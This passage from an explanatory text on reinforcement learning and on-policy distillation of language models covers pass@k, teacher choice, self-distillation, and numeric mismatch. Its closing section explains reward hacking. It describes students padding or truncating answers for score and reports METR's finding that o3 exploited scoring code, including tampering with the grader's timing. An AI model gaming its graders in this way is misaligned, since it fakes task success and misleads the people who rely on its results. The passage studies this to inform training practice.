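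In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far RL extends the range of problems a model can solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. RL-trained models did better than their base models when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already sample, and that it often narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

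A made-up example shows how both results can be true. A base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. After RL, it solves the first in 95% of attempts but the second in 0.01%.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 47.5% | 51% |

Most users want the model after RL, because they ask once. But further RL would have little chance of recovering the second problem.

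One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, RL did extend what the model could solve.

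Another reply is that the RL runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They report that it solved some problems the base model did not, however many attempts the base model had. That fits the four-step example, in which training on easier problems makes a hard one solvable. The two positions are compatible if ordinary RL runs mostly sharpen existing abilities and longer, more varied runs sometimes combine those abilities into new ones.

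A teacher doesn't remove the limit. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted on-policy distillation to problems the student currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight would move in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The same pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the training problems were not concentrated on failures.

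### Why new facts and skills usually come from other text

If a model gives all 365 dates equal probability of being someone's birthday, it needs 365 guesses on average to get it right, and each wrong guess rules out only one date. A single sentence in a reference text gives the answer. Trial and error is even less practical for a name or a long proof. Developers therefore usually teach new facts and methods with text from other sources, and use on-policy training to make the model apply them reliably.

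The same order helped in distillation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a base model with 1.7 billion parameters on 200,000 answers written by its teacher, then began on-policy distillation. Throughout the on-policy stage, this model stayed ahead of one that had started on-policy distillation straight away with the same teacher and prompts. The comparison isn't quite even, because the first model also had more training, but the second model did not make up for its poor start by practising.

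### When the teacher's advice is poor

On-policy distillation trains the student on prefixes it will meet in use, but the teacher has to judge prefixes it would never have written. Jiang (2026) describes this in *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* as moving the shift in prefixes from the student to the teacher.

*The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that a Qwen3 teacher with 14 billion parameters answered 62.1% of a set of difficult science questions correctly by itself, but only 46.0% when it had to continue reasoning that a student had begun. Li and colleagues took student solutions of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them at various points and had a teacher finish them. The teacher's continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000.

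Some of that decline would occur even with a perfectly reliable teacher, because a later cut leaves less of the solution to improve. The training runs are better evidence that the teacher's advice gets worse as rollouts get longer. Li and colleagues tried six limits on rollout length, and about 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. Training became unstable late in the run at 10,000 and 15,000 tokens. In the longest rollouts, the student first became erratic near the end of its answers, and the problem then spread towards the beginning.

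A higher-scoring model can also be a worse teacher. Li and colleagues distilled two teachers into the same student, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The first teacher was a version of the student that had been trained with RL, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between their scores. The second had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher than the first, but the student didn't improve at all. When the larger teacher was distilled into the RL-trained model, that model lost everything it had gained from RL.

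The larger teacher gave the correct solution a higher average score per token than the incorrect one in 75% of pairs, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. But on-policy distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's choice of each token, and the larger teacher's choices resembled those the student had made before RL. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a teacher whose reasoning habits are similar to the student's but which has some ability the student lacks. Training the student on the teacher's answers first can bring their habits closer, as can using prompts from the teacher's own later training. Those prompts also made the student's output less varied, so the researchers suggest mixing in others.

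#### One token at a time

Many developers score only the token the student wrote. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that most of these scores were negative, so much of the training depended on a small number of positive tokens. In one example, the student got stuck repeating itself and the teacher gave a high probability to nearly every repeated token, as we should expect from a model that predicts how a text will continue.

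Some penalties were unrelated to quality. If the student and teacher split the same marker into tokens differently, the teacher gives a low probability to a piece it would have split elsewhere. Fu and colleagues tried leaving such markers out of the score. They also replaced the single-token score with a comparison over the teacher's most likely tokens. The table shows the average score on five mathematics tests.

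| Training | Mathematics only | Mathematics and household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Single-token score | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| Single-token score, markers left out | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Comparison over likely tokens | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Comparison over likely tokens, markers left out | 41.5 | 38.6 |

The new comparison improved the result by 19.8% in the mixed training. But in the mathematics-only training, leaving out the markers alone accounted for most of the gain. Much of that came from five more correct answers on a single 30-question exam, so small differences in the table mean little. Li and colleagues found that the single-token score worked about as well as comparing 4, 16 or 64 tokens. Their teacher was an RL-trained version of the student, so a finer comparison probably had less to correct.

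#### Collapse into "maybe"

Training can fail when the loss compares only a short list of tokens. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* describes a run that used reverse KL over 20 tokens. Training went well at first, but around step 700 the rollouts grew longer and filled up with words such as "wait" and "but". By step 1,000 the model wrote almost only "maybe".

The cause lies partly in the loss. Write $S$ for the list of tokens, and $p$ and $q$ for the student's and teacher's probabilities. The gradient of the shortened sum is

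$$\nabla \sum_{v \in S} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_{v \in S} p(v)\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + 1\right]\nabla\log p(v).$$

The terms that come from the "+1" cancel over the whole vocabulary, because probabilities always add up to 1, but they don't cancel over a list of 20 tokens. For a fixed list, the loss is smallest when the student gives each listed token only $1/e$, or 37%, of the teacher's probability. The student's remaining probability goes to tokens off the list, which the loss ignores.

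The problem disappears if the program treats the log-ratio as a fixed weight, as RL does with an advantage, or rescales both sets of probabilities so that each sums to 1 over the list. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* also recommends a short round of SFT for the student and RL for the teacher before distillation. A teacher with 1.7 billion parameters that was trained with RL worked better than one with 8 billion that was not.

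#### Advice that nobody follows up

Even a perfect teacher would have trouble teaching recovery this way. Suppose the student has written "1+2=4, 4+3=7", and the teacher would now write "wait, 1+2=3, 3+3=6". The update can make "wait" more likely, but the student's rollout continues with "so 7", and the teacher's next feedback is about what follows those words. Jiang points out that the student never sees the rest of the correction. He and his co-workers instead have the teacher rewrite the student's attempt, keeping the useful parts, and then distil along the corrected version. This takes another round of generation, and it fails if the teacher can't correct the mistake either.

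### A teacher that has seen the solution

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with a worked solution in its prompt. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models that write long reasoning before they answer. All five scored worse on three mathematics competitions. The drops ranged from 0.8 percentage points for an OLMo model to 6.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a relative drop of 17%.

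| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| A copy of the student with the solution | 30.8% |

Showing the same larger teacher the solution turned a gain into a loss. The student wrote its own text in all three training runs, so on-policy training did not cause the loss.

A teacher that has been given the answer can train a student to express less doubt. In one rollout that reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" as it began to reconsider a step. The informed teacher gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did (a log-probability difference of 12.7). After training with the informed Qwen3-8B teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9, while training with the ordinary teacher barely changed the rate. This resembles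 the mismatch in fine-tuning on better-informed answers, where the student learns the teacher's confidence without the information behind it. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't shown that the drop in such words caused the lower accuracy.

The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed to reason at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they had learned to reason more briefly. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they lost the benefit that longer reasoning usually brings. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm, and turning off long reasoning during training left Qwen3-4B's accuracy unchanged. Neither change made self-distillation reliably useful for these models, and Kaur and colleagues offer no complete fix.

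Even where self-distillation works, it isn't clear that the solution helps. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) replaced the right solution with a worked solution to a different problem. When students answered without long reasoning, the unrelated solution gave the best average accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, and with Qwen3-8B it beat the right solution by 9 to 11 points. The students may have learned a general way of working from the example. With the smallest model, average accuracy rose but the share of problems solved at least once in 12 attempts fell slightly, much as Yue and colleagues found for RL.

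*The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reaches a compatible conclusion. Self-distillation worked when the extra information given to the teacher was a rule that applied to every question, such as a fixed instruction about style. It failed when the teacher was given a separate solution for each mathematics problem, because no single policy can match the teacher on every problem without access to those solutions.

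### Almost on-policy

Training that developers call on-policy is usually only approximately on-policy. To save time, one set of processors may generate new rollouts while another is still updating the model, so the rollouts come from weights a few versions old. Developers also tend to use different programs for sampling and training, which can give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

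The differences come from rounding. In BF16, a common 16-bit format for numbers, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore rounds back to 1, and so does adding 0.003 again. But if the two small numbers are added together first, adding their sum, 0.006, to 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. Programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results, and the fastest order often depends on how many requests the computer is handling at once.

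Write $\mu$ for the probabilities that the sampling program used and $p_\theta$ for those of the model in training. The importance ratio of a rollout $y$ is

$$\rho(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t} \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Multiplying each rollout's update by the ratio $\rho$ makes the average update the same as if the current model had written the text. But small differences between the sampling and training programs compound over a long rollout. In Yu and colleagues' standard set-up, the sampling program's log-probability for a token was 0.0008 higher than the training program's on average. Over 10,000 tokens, that adds up to a difference of 8, which makes the whole text about 3,000 times less likely under the training program than under the sampling program. A few rollouts can then dominate an update, so developers often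 cap the ratio or correct each token separately. Correcting tokens separately ignores how earlier differences affected which prefixes the sampler reached.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how to remove the rounding differences. The researchers sent a large Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most probable token. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the calculations the same, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, keeping the order the same raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

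They then made the sampling and training programs agree exactly in an RL run. When the programs were mismatched and nothing corrected for it, the reward had collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly with exact agreement, and also with mismatched programs and importance weighting. Either exact on-policy training or importance weighting was therefore enough to prevent the collapse in this run.

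In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the number format instead. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but its steps near 1 are eight times finer than BF16's and its range is much smaller. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole texts about 24 times smaller. They tested it on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound method should be able to reach nearly 100%. In BF16, ordinary RL peaked at 73% with one software framework and 84% with another, then got worse. The one correction that avoided collapse reached 95%. RL with FP16 reached 99%. On the 2024 AIME competition, accuracy was 39% with FP16 and 34% with that correction. FP16's smaller range may cause trouble in very large models.

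On-policy distillation is much less sensitive than RL to a mismatch between the model that generates the samples and the model being trained. In Yu and colleagues' tests, distillation tolerated more than 200 times the standard mismatch and failed at about twice that level, while two RL methods broke down at about 12 and 60 times the standard mismatch. They attribute the difference to the feedback. In distillation, once the student matches the teacher, every token's advantage is zero, regardless of which model wrote the prefix. In RL, correct answers keep earning a reward, and the resulting updates cancel out only if the samples come from the current model.

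Developers can use this tolerance to save time. Rollouts from weights up to four versions old trained the student as well as fresh ones. Combining older rollouts with 8-bit numbers in most of the sampling program brought the student to the same quality 1.62 times faster. Training failed when every layer used 8-bit numbers. Yu and colleagues also cite two methods that sample all the rollouts once, from the student before training starts, and still match ordinary on-policy distillation in many settings. For distillation, it often seems enough for the text to come from something close to the student.

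### The model learns what the score rewards

RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, including ways of getting a high score without doing the task. This problem is worse when real successes are rare. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts but happens to exploit a flaw in the grader once in 100, about 99% of its first rewards will come from the flaw. Each update then makes the exploit more common. Imitation carries less of this risk, because reference answers contain an exploit only if their author used one.

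Right-or-wrong scores encourage guessing, which is a mild example of a model exploiting a flaw in its score. A teacher's score can have flaws too. In Gu and colleagues' work, its preference for short texts led students to write empty answers. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* describes students that padded their answers or cut them short to improve their scores instead of reasoning better. Limiting extreme token scores reduced the problem.

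Exploits also turn up in tests of finished models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring code. In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program and interfered with how the grader measured time. METR tested o3 after training, so the report can't show which rewards taught the model to do this.
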